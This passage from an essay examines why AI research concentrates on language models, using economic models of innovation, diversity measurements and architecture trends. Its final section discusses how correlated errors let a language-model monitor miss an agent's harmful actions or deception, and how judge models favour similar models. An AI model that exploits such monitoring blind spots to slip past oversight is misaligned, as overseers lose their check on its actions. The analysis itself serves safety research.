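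*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains why markets may neglect technologies that will be useful only later. Until the 2000s, transport companies put nearly all their research into petrol vehicles, although many people expected that alternatives would eventually have a large market. An inventor who improved an electric car too early could expect others to improve on her work before anyone wanted to buy it.

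Suppose an invention makes a technology 20% better. A scientist can work on the technology in use now or on an alternative that has a 50% chance of replacing it in the next period. Either way, somebody else has a 90% chance of building on the invention before then and taking all the later profits. Under Acemoglu's formulas, success with the current technology is worth 21 times as much to the scientist as success with the alternative, because only the current technology pays immediately. It is worth only 2.7 times as much to society, because people benefit from the later improvements no matter who profits from them.

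In Acemoglu's model, scientists' bias towards the current technology increases as later improvements become more likely, so it should be strong in a field that moves as fast as AI. If a company spent three years on a rival architecture, others might overtake its early work before it could sell anything. But the result is theoretical, and Acemoglu warns that even several cases where more variety would have been better in hindsight would not prove that it was worth pursuing given what was known at the time.

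He suggests that differences among researchers could partly remedy this. Some will pursue the neglected work when a profit-maximising company would not, because they are unusually good at it, unusually optimistic about it or less interested in money.

Companies may also repeat each other's failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research, which could bring a large prize or turn out to be a dead end. A firm that reaches the dead end switches to a safer project with a smaller prize. It doesn't warn its rival, because the rival can't compete for the smaller prize while still working on the risky project. The rival therefore keeps spending time on research that the first firm already knows will fail.

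Secrecy can also make a firm give up too early. If it has found nothing and seen no success from its rival, it may conclude that a good line of research is a dead end. In Akcigit and Liu's model, only the less productive firm makes this mistake. They propose that a third party collect fees from both firms and pay whichever firm reports a dead end. They contrast secretive industries with the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians worked on an unsolved problem in public, quickly discarded each other's bad ideas and solved it in 37 days.

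MiniMax published the weaknesses of its early hybrid, something firms in this model avoid doing. The leading developers publish much less about how they build their systems, so they could be repeating each other's failed experiments without knowing it.

### LeCun's account

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. In a January 2026 New York Times interview, available from DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd'*, he complained of a "herd effect" that leaves little room for approaches that may be more promising in the long term. He also thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, but that is a separate claim, since companies could be herding towards a good method.

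French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* summarises his explanation at the VivaTech conference, which was that every developer poaches the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks, so none can risk taking a different approach.

If developers do share their engineers, their agreement is weaker evidence that they have chosen well. Five research directors who trained in the same laboratory may share its blind spots, so their five opinions may be worth little more than one. However, engineers who change jobs know which experiments failed at their last company, so poaching probably leads companies to repeat fewer of each other's failed experiments.

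Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a pay scheme in which a fund manager earns less if she falls behind a standard portfolio, so she moves her own closer to it. Shared benchmarks have a similar effect on AI developers, because a developer whose new design does worse on the usual tests will look like a failure, even if the design is better at something the tests don't measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues that shared tools and benchmarks narrow the search for new methods, although shared tools cause lock-in rather than herding.

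The claim that no company can risk deviating could mean that it would lose customers by working on something else, or that its managers are afraid of looking foolish. In the first case the company is responding to the prize, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, while in the second it is herding to protect its managers' reputations.

LeCun's experience at Meta fits Acemoglu's account better than either. For years, he and his colleagues worked on world models, which predict what will happen in the world, including the effects of a system's own actions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported the work. Then in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory to link Meta's researchers with the team that built its language models, and the laboratory's short-term goals began to take up the researchers' time. LeCun also objected to talk of restricting what they could publish. Meta could afford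 to fund an alternative, but supported it less when its current products were in trouble.

### Jones's account

Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, said at the TED AI conference in San Francisco that an influx of money and talent had narrowed AI research. According to VentureBeat, he blamed pressure from investors who want returns and from researchers trying to stand out in a crowded field. He said that anyone doing standard AI research should assume three or four other groups are doing much the same thing, so people rush their papers and keep checking whether somebody else has published first.

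Three or four groups working on the same idea is what one would expect from Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. Jones also described behavior closer to that of Scharfstein and Stein's managers. He doubted that researchers hired for a million dollars a year feel free to try wild ideas, and thought they were more likely to pick easy projects that prove their worth. AI researchers may create some of the pressure themselves, if they overestimate the risk of being beaten, as structural biologists did.

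He contrasted this with how he and his colleagues came up with the transformer at Google. The idea grew out of conversations over lunch, and managers didn't press them to work on any particular project or publish a certain number of papers. This is one success, and O'Reilly's objection to books about giant companies applies to it too, because researchers who had as much freedom and produced nothing don't get invited to describe it at conferences.

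Both men have an interest in what they say. LeCun founded AMI Labs to build world models, and *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that he was raising $1 billion for it. Jones co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and is its chief technology officer. He has cut back his work on transformers to look for a successor, and he called the freedom his company offers "a really, really good way of getting talent." But both men know the industry from the inside and have staked their careers on these views.

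Their companies are evidence against the strongest version of their complaint, that nobody can deviate, since LeCun sought $1 billion to do so. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes another case, the computer scientist Louis Castricato, who in his eighth year of studying language models began to feel that he was hitting a dead end. New companies can evidently specialise in something other than language models, but this may be harder for an established developer, which has a language model to defend.

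### Whether developers agree because the method works

Another explanation besides herding is that developers keep choosing language models because the models keep improving. Rayan Krishnan, who runs the testing company Vals AI, told the New York Times that progress was not slowing down and that the models could keep taking on new tasks. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agreed with LeCun that language models don't lead to true intelligence. But he said they were increasingly useful in lucrative work such as programming, and that LeCun's own methods were unproven.

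Anthropic's sales support this reply. Its revenue has grown so fast that a company that ignored its competitors and considered only what customers would pay for might well build a language model. Jones partly conceded the point when he said that the technology is so powerful and flexible that people have stopped looking for something better, and that more of them would look if it were worse. It can be sensible to put less effort into searching for alternatives when the current method works well.

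Public results also make it unlikely that a cascade keeps developers on language models. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, people see who adopted something but never how well it worked for them. But anyone can test a new language model within hours of its release. If a cascade had led developers to choose language models by mistake, poor results would have exposed the mistake years ago.

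However, those results are about the method developers chose and provide little evidence about methods nobody has tried at the same scale. A cascade could still form around rejecting one of these untried methods. If two respected developers drop an architecture after small experiments, others may infer that it doesn't work and never test it themselves. Developers could then succeed with language models for years without learning whether the rejected design would have done better.

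### How to tell the causes apart

Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that investors' motives can be inferred from records of what they bought, because such records leave out what the investors privately expected. Lists of which architecture each developer uses have the same problem. Developers' internal test results and forecasts from before they made their choices would help. If the results usually favoured the design the developer later chose, that would suggest independent agreement. In a cascade, developers would have adopted the design despite their own unfavourable results, because others had adopted it.

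MiniMax's return to full attention is a small piece of evidence of this kind, because the company acted on its own tests. Other developers could have followed it and abandoned hybrids, but most of the 2026 releases that Tan and colleagues surveyed were hybrids. Developers seem to follow their own results more than each other's decisions, at least when choosing a type of attention. Nobody has comparable evidence about the choice of a language model over something quite different.

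DeepSeek had less need than most developers to impress outside investors, but it builds language models too. Fear of investors' disapproval is therefore unlikely to fully explain why so many developers build them. DeepSeek could still have been following a cascade, or pursuing the same prize as other developers.

Developers' reactions to a good public result for another architecture would be more informative. In a cascade, one convincing result could make many of them switch. Managers protecting their reputations would probably wait for a respected competitor to switch first, so they would not be alone if the new architecture failed. Developers all pursuing the biggest prize might already have known that the alternative was promising, and would switch only when it looked profitable.

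Researchers could also test these explanations directly with a survey experiment like the one Hill and Stein ran on biologists. They could ask AI researchers to choose between a popular design and a neglected one, and randomly vary what each person reads first. Some would read that the companies using the popular design had never tested the other. If this made them more willing to choose the neglected design, they had been relying on those companies' judgement, as people do in a cascade. Others would read that nobody would find out what they had chosen, which should matter only to people worried about their reputations. A third group would read that the neglected design carried a larger prize. If none of this changed many answers, the AI researchers most likely think the popular design is better.

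## How narrow AI research has become, and whether it matters

A field in which everyone works on the same method may advance quickly, but it has few alternatives if that method stops improving. How exposed AI is to this risk depends on how varied its research is and how long it would take to change methods.

### Measuring research diversity

Researchers who study diversity usually divide it into variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly people spread their effort over them) and disparity (how different the topics are from each other).

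Balance can change a lot while variety stays the same. If a field has 100 papers, 25 on each of four topics, two papers picked at random have a 25% chance of sharing a topic. If one topic has 85 papers and the other three have five each, the chance is 73%. Economists call this figure the Herfindahl index and also use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

The Rao–Stirling index also accounts for disparity, or how different the topics are. It is the average distance between the topics of two randomly chosen papers, counting the distance as zero if they share a topic. A field split evenly between two topics scores 0.1 if they are 0.2 apart and 0.4 if they are 0.8 apart. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each has, so a field can score high even if nearly everyone works on one topic, as long as a few people still work on very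 different ones.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied all three measures to AI papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before formal review. Their data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how narrow the field is now. They used an algorithm to sort words from the abstracts into 750 topics, then dropped 193 that were too general or hard to interpret. They treated two topics as close if the same papers often covered both.

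By the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as researchers found new uses for deep learning, and then levelled off from about 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The results were similar when Klinger and colleagues changed how they identified AI papers, used another algorithm to find topics, or took the same number of papers from each year, though some of these checks showed a decline at the end of the period. The evidence therefore suggests that by 2020 the field had stopped becoming more diverse. It may also have been narrowing, but the evidence for that is weaker.

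### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one author at a company with papers that had none. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers of each kind from after 2015, the company papers were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning. Universities did more work on health, law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning.

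The difference between companies and universities is less clear at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were clearly narrower in five of the regressions and clearly broader in none. But nine of the regressions, including three of those five, also had a separate term for each organisation, which can't be distinguished from the effect of being a company because no company in the data became a university. Of the other nine, two showed companies to be clearly narrower. The estimates also put the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. Prestigious universities work closely with companies,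 so the larger divide may be between the leading institutions of both kinds and everyone else.

Companies could also narrow the field by influencing what other researchers study. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as other papers, after adjusting for year and topic. If researchers follow the papers they cite, a fairly small number of company papers could shape what many people work on. But the citations may just reflect good work, and Klinger and colleagues did not test whether researchers who cited company papers then changed their own topics.

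### Newer measurements

The most recent figures cover computer science as a whole. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the technical terms in randomly chosen pairs of papers, drawn from about 440,000 papers from 2015 to 2025. The average distance between two papers fell almost steadily over the decade, and slightly more slowly after 2021. Computer scientists were therefore converging well before ChatGPT appeared. Bekkerman and colleagues think this is because more researchers were working on deep learning and generative AI.

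This decline doesn't show that AI research itself became narrower. If AI's share of computer science papers grew from 20% to 50%, the chance that two randomly chosen papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%. Computer science would look more uniform even if AI research were as varied as before.

Some of the fall in diversity may also come from changes in how people write. Health and life sciences seemed to lose diversity too, but most of that decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licences and authors' roles. They didn't make this correction for computer science, where papers also became more standardised. For instance, the share with a related-work section rose from 32% to 66%.

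The number of papers on large language models at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Across all the conferences that paper covers, large language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic during 2024.

But researchers can use the same method for many purposes. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds that research moved from model size and basic perception to safety, agents and systems that combine text with images. A measure based on topics would count a language model for doctors and one for lawyers as quite different, even if they had the same architecture. It would probably count papers on full attention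 and linear attention as similar. None of these studies measures how many architectures researchers are trying.

### How benchmarks favoured deep learning

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the dominance of deep learning to a change in how AI researchers judged each other's work. Until the 1980s, most of them tried to write down the rules of thought, and rival schools argued about theory without settling much. Funders lost patience, and in 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, proposed a contest for speech recognition. Each team would test its program on recordings it had not used before, the most accurate would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

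The first contest, in 1987, set a program built on hand-written rules against a statistical one that learned from data. The statistical program won narrowly, then decisively the following year, when five more teams took part. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but the contest did more to change minds than years of debate.

For the next 25 years, researchers judged methods by other standards as well as benchmarks. They often published learning curves, which show how accurate a program is after 100 examples, 1,000 examples and so on, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Several families of methods were about equally accurate, and each had other strengths. For example, decision trees were easy to understand, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees.

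In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as that of a network from 1989, but it ran on graphics chips and had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Neural networks improved with more data and computing power, while the other methods gained less from them. The number of publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013. Work on the other methods continued at about the same level, so their share of the rapidly growing field shrank.

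Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks then kept researchers on the dominant methods. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. Companies had a similar reason to keep enlarging their models, since a new idea might produce nothing. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep-learning library at Google, told Koch and Peterson that "you can always squeeze some extra juice out of scale."

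But benchmarks have also helped outsiders. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that it took striking results on a familiar test to overcome the stigma around deep learning. In both 1987 and 2012, a benchmark result helped a neglected method displace the favourite. However, benchmarks disadvantage methods that are not yet competitive but might be in ten years, and neural networks were in that position for most of the time between those dates.

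The history can't show how much of deep learning's rise was due to benchmarks and how much to its merits. Even without benchmarks, people who wanted to recognise images or translate text would have noticed that it worked better. Koch and Peterson accept that AI progressed fastest under this system, and they consider it impossible to say whether such a monoculture is better or worse than open-ended research.

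### One architecture for every task

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe two waves of unification in AI research. In the first, deep learning removed much of the need for a different method in each area. The second came with the transformer and went further. Before it, vision researchers mostly used convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, while language researchers mostly used recurrent ones. By 2022 transformers led the main benchmarks in vision, language and speech recognition, and researchers in different areas could read each other's papers much more easily.

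Scientists generally admire unification, but Fishman and Hancox-Li doubt that their reasons apply to AI. Physicists expect a few laws to explain many things because all matter consists of the same particles. AI researchers would have a similar reason to expect one design to suit every task if that design copied the brain, which handles every task, but artificial neural networks don't copy the brain closely. In 1998, a researcher listed six features that a brain-like network would need at minimum. Artificial networks had two of them then and have moved little closer since. Convolutional networks drew on studies of the visual cortex, but researchers dropped them for transformers, which had no biological inspiration.

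The transformer's results in translation and vision give less assurance that it will work on the next task than a shared physical basis would, though an engineer may argue that those results are justification enough. Fishman and Hancox-Li also warn of path dependency, or lock-in.

### Where the alternatives stand in 2026

Alternatives to full attention are doing well. In 2025, Moonshot published Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter hybrid of linear and full attention. Its report, *Kimi Linear*, describes it as the first such hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is essentially the same design with 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next is also a hybrid, with three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention.

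K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention, which can cover the whole text, in the other 24. In K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released for download in November, those 24 layers use sparse attention instead, with the same limit of 2,048 tokens as MiniMax's M3. K3.1 Pro is one of the best open-weight models, and none of its layers use full attention.

According to Moonshot's site for K3 (Kimi, 2026), the model gets about 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of compute as its predecessor, K2. That figure combines the effects of the architecture, the training method and the data. Moonshot also acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours of its launch, though, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 led a ranking based on people's blind comparisons of web pages made by different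 models, ahead of every closed model.

Models with no full attention at all have also become competitive among models small enough for phones and laptops, where memory is scarce. Fichtl and colleagues collected published scores for models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Samba combines sliding-window attention with a running summary, and RWKV-7 relies on a running summary alone:

| Test | Qwen2.5 (full attention) | Samba | RWKV-7 |
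|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 60.9 | 48.0 | 43.3 |
| **Easy school science** | 75.5 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| **Physical common sense** | 75.8 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| **Choosing how a passage continues** | 67.9 | 49.7 | 70.8 |

The developers trained these models on different data, so the scores only roughly show how the architectures compare. Among models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, Fichtl and colleagues found few alternatives to transformers, and well-tuned transformers still did better. They expect full attention to remain central to the most advanced models for the foreseeable future, with hybrids catching up fast.

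One reason they give is that a running summary of fixed size can't hold everything in a text of unlimited length. Their second argument is now weaker. They cite proofs that certain tasks, such as finding the most similar documents in a collection, can't be done in fewer steps than full attention takes. These proofs assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a weaker version of the hypothesis, and therefore the hypothesis itself. Faster methods for those tasks may still not exist, but the proofs no longer rule them out.

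Alternatives to the whole language-model recipe receive much less money. LeCun was seeking $1 billion for AMI Labs, about what OpenAI planned to spend on compute every week of 2026. The comparison is crude, because a research company needs less compute than one serving hundreds of millions of people, and large developers also fund some research outside the recipe, as Google did with AlphaFold. Governments are unlikely to close the gap. Koch and Peterson report that the American government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

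### Why narrowness could be costly

Klinger and colleagues give three reasons for AI research to pursue several approaches. A field with alternatives can recover if its main approach has a serious flaw. A less popular method may better serve some users, such as hospitals that need to understand a decision. And new methods often combine old ones, as when the Go program AlphaGo combined deep learning with an older technique for searching through possible moves.

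Deep learning is the best historical example of the first reason. Neural networks were out of favour by the early 2000s, but a small group of researchers kept working on them. When fast graphics chips and large collections of images became available, these researchers already had the methods and experience to use them. If everyone had moved to the more successful methods of 2003, somebody would have had to rebuild that expertise first.

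People who improve a method one step at a time can also miss a better one that requires several changes at once. Suppose an old architecture with an old training method scores 6. Changing only the architecture lowers the score to 4, and changing only the training method lowers it to 5, but changing both raises it to 9. A team that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 6. A second team that starts with the new architecture scores only 4, but would reach 9 by changing its training method. If it copies the first team's method as soon as it sees the higher score, neither team finds the combination that scores 9.

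*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities of researchers who face many linked choices of this kind. When researchers copied their most successful neighbours more often, the community improved faster at first but explored less in the long run. The simulation is about scientists in general. Copying is less harmful if the choices are independent, because each change can then be judged separately. MiniMax found that replacing full attention with sparse attention was close to an independent choice. A change from language models to world models would probably affect the data, the training and the tests together.

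### Whether language models are near a limit

People who call language models a dead end mean different things. Some think the models will never reach human-level intelligence, while others think they will soon stop improving. They also disagree about how much of the current approach developers would have to replace. As Scott Alexander points out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the successor could still be a form of deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

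In late 2026, language-model systems solved open problems in mathematics and computer science, which models that could only repeat existing work would not have done. These results fit badly with the claim that improvement will soon stop. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The same month, an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In November, both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes these proofs in *I've been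 drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The results are weaker evidence about whether language models can do everything people can. A computer can check a proof step by step, so a developer can automatically reward a model for correct proofs and discard thousands of failed attempts. Nobody can check as easily whether a business plan is sound or whether a robot will work in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun's case for world models rests on tasks like these, and a model could be better at mathematics than any person and still do them poorly.

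Several of the proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs by fixed logical rules. Automated logic belongs to the symbolic side of AI, which lost ground as deep learning grew. It is useful to language models now because some people kept developing it, so this success of the dominant approach is also an argument for research diversity.

Before 2024, Chollet thought scaling had been giving diminishing returns for years. He guessed that raising the cost of a training run from $1 million to $100 million had made models perhaps twice as good. Scaling laws also imply diminishing returns, but a model can suddenly become able to do valuable work even when its loss falls slowly. Developers have also changed what they scale. Alexander lists training on human feedback, which produced chatbots in 2022, and long chains of reasoning, which followed in 2024, as landmarks comparable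 to the transformer. A critic who correctly predicted that larger pretraining runs would disappoint could therefore still be wrong about language models, because the way developers build them has changed since 2022.

### How quickly developers could switch

Alexander argues that a limit would not delay AI for long even if the critics are right about it. He starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the median estimate is that the next advance of that size will come in nine years.

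His figures match a simple formula. If the last such advance was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next is *a* / (*a* + *t*). That chance is 50% when *t* equals *a*, and 75% when *t* is a third of *a*. The formula therefore gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, within a little over five years.

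The estimate rests on a single interval, which is very little data, and the result depends on which past event the next one has to match. Alexander's list also includes the multi-layer network of 1967, and an advance on that scale would have a 25% chance of arriving within about 20 years. He thinks the formula is too cautious, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them. But more researchers help only if some of them look for something new, and LeCun and Jones say they don't.

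His second argument doesn't depend on the formula. As long as extra compute keeps improving language models, frontier developers have no reason to risk anything else. If that stopped, they would spend "a few months" trying the proposals they already had. Whatever worked would improve quickly, because they would already own enough compute to train it at full size. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, and by his account most of that time was spent scaling up.

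The change in attention mechanisms partly supports him. Moonshot went from a 48-billion-parameter hybrid in 2025 to one 58 times as large in July 2026, and MiniMax also switched quickly to sparse attention. But both new designs fitted into a familiar recipe and used much of the existing software.

The switch to deep learning was a larger change, and it was fast by academic standards. In 2013 supporters of deep learning founded their own conference, which became one of the three most influential in the field within a few years (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025). The same paper, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who kept to their old subjects published more papers than those who moved, but after 2012 their work drew fewer citations. Scientists who had been most successful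 before, or who belonged to established teams, were the slowest to adapt.

A company can change direction faster than a profession, because its managers can reassign staff and hire newcomers. Still, the leading developers now employ the people who were most successful with language models. If Bao and colleagues' pattern holds, those people may be slow to see the merits of a replacement, and a company less invested in language models may adopt it first.

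The estimate of "a few months" also leaves out the time needed to prepare the proposals. AlexNet's design was 23 years old in 2012, and researchers had known for five years that graphics chips could train such networks much faster. If a new approach ran poorly on today's AI chips, developers could not make good use of the compute they own, and new chips take years to design. Alexander is probably right about an approach already tested at moderate size on ordinary AI chips, but a delay of several years seems more likely for one that exists only in a few papers.

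### Insurance against a limit

Whether language models are a dead end is a separate question from whether the world spends enough on alternatives, though the two are easily confused. Spending on alternatives could be too low even if language models go on to succeed at everything, just as a homeowner can have too little fire insurance even if the house never burns.

Suppose language models have a 10% chance of stalling, and that having an alternative ready if they do would be worth $500 billion to society, because it would save several years of delay. Suppose also that a $10 billion research programme has an even chance of producing that alternative. The programme's expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $25 billion, so society should pay for it. The money would still have a 95% chance of looking wasted afterwards, either because language models never stalled or because the programme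 failed.

A developer would still refuse to pay if its rivals could copy the result. If it kept only a fifth of the benefit, it would expect to get back $5 billion after spending $10 billion. Acemoglu's model of neglected technologies gives another reason for underinvestment, because others may overtake early work on an alternative before it earns anything.

With these numbers, the programme is not worthwhile for society if the chance of a stall is below 4%, or if developers could switch so quickly without preparation that being ready would save less than $200 billion. The proofs of 2026 are a reason to lower the estimated chance of a stall, and Alexander's argument, if correct, lowers the estimated saving. Neither shows that the programme is worthless as insurance, and nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

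Part of Alexander's argument supports more research into alternatives. If frontier developers won't pursue new paradigms while language models keep improving, someone else will have to develop the proposals. Developers have tried many kinds of attention because reducing the compute it needs brings immediate benefits, so the risk of missing a better kind is fairly well addressed. Replacing the whole approach offers no such early benefit, and universities and small companies do most of the work on it.

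Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity is useless. A researcher may stick to an old method out of habit, or because she can't afford the chips for a new one. Governments that want to support alternatives therefore must work out which neglected ideas are promising, but the researchers who know most about them are also the ones asking for money. Officials are also tempted to back whatever is already winning, especially if they believe their country is in a race.

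A small group kept neural network research going in the 2000s, which suggests that keeping an approach alive can cost far less than scaling it up. But some designs have faults that appear only in large models, as MiniMax discovered with its early hybrids. So testing an alternative properly may now cost much more than it did when a network with 60 million parameters was enough to convince researchers.

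## What a shared architecture does to safety

If all developers build similar models, the models may fail in the same situations, and a model used to check another may miss its mistakes. But safety researchers can apply what they learn about one model to others like it. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether a disaster would require several models to fail together or only one to fail.

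### Failing together and failing separately

Suppose three models each err in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If instead half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a falsehood in text that all three learned from, that cause alone makes all three fail together in 5% of cases.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors from a common cause |
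|---|---|---|
| **All three models fail** | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| **At least two fail** | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| **At least one fails** | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The common cause makes it 50 times as likely that all three fail together, but less likely that at least one fails, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer cases.

The top row matters most when models check each other. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model to monitor an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. A harmful action gets through only if the agent attempts it and the monitor misses it. The bottom row matters if one model's failure is enough for a catastrophe, as in Gan's scenario, where an accident at any developer destroys the value of all three. In that case, models that fail together are safer than models that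 fail separately at the same error rate.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models make the same errors much more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

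Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two strangers might choose the same one. But a monitor that makes the same mistake as the agent won't catch it, whatever the reason they both make it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are, adjusting for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Two models that match in this way on 91% of questions are halfway from 82% to 100%, so they score 0.5. The paper refines this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it puts on each option.

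Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data. If the trend continues, models will share more blind spots just as people rely on them more to check each other.

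Models also grade similar models more generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen only 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

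Taking the majority answer from several models can be less accurate than asking the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

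Forecasters can express the loss as a number of independent opinions. Averaging *k* forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ reduces random error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasting errors. By this formula the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that the paper gives.

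Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect people outside AI companies. They had models rank real CVs for employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

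Most of this evidence comes from test questions with one right answer, and much of it from models that are now old. It is of little direct use in predicting whether two models would both deceive their users or both fail to notice a sabotaged program. But it does show that two models having different names is poor evidence that they will fail independently.

### A different monitor or a better one

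Developers might hope to solve the problem by choosing a monitor from another company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. The researchers recorded each model's judgements of whether statements were true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), to make the same judgements. The study focused on false agreement, in which both models in a pair accept a false statement.

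If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false statements that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false statements are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

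Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across families for one kind of probe. Pairing models from different families lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two families had only one model each and those models were less accurate than average. Without those families, it stayed at 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking whether its models came from different companies.

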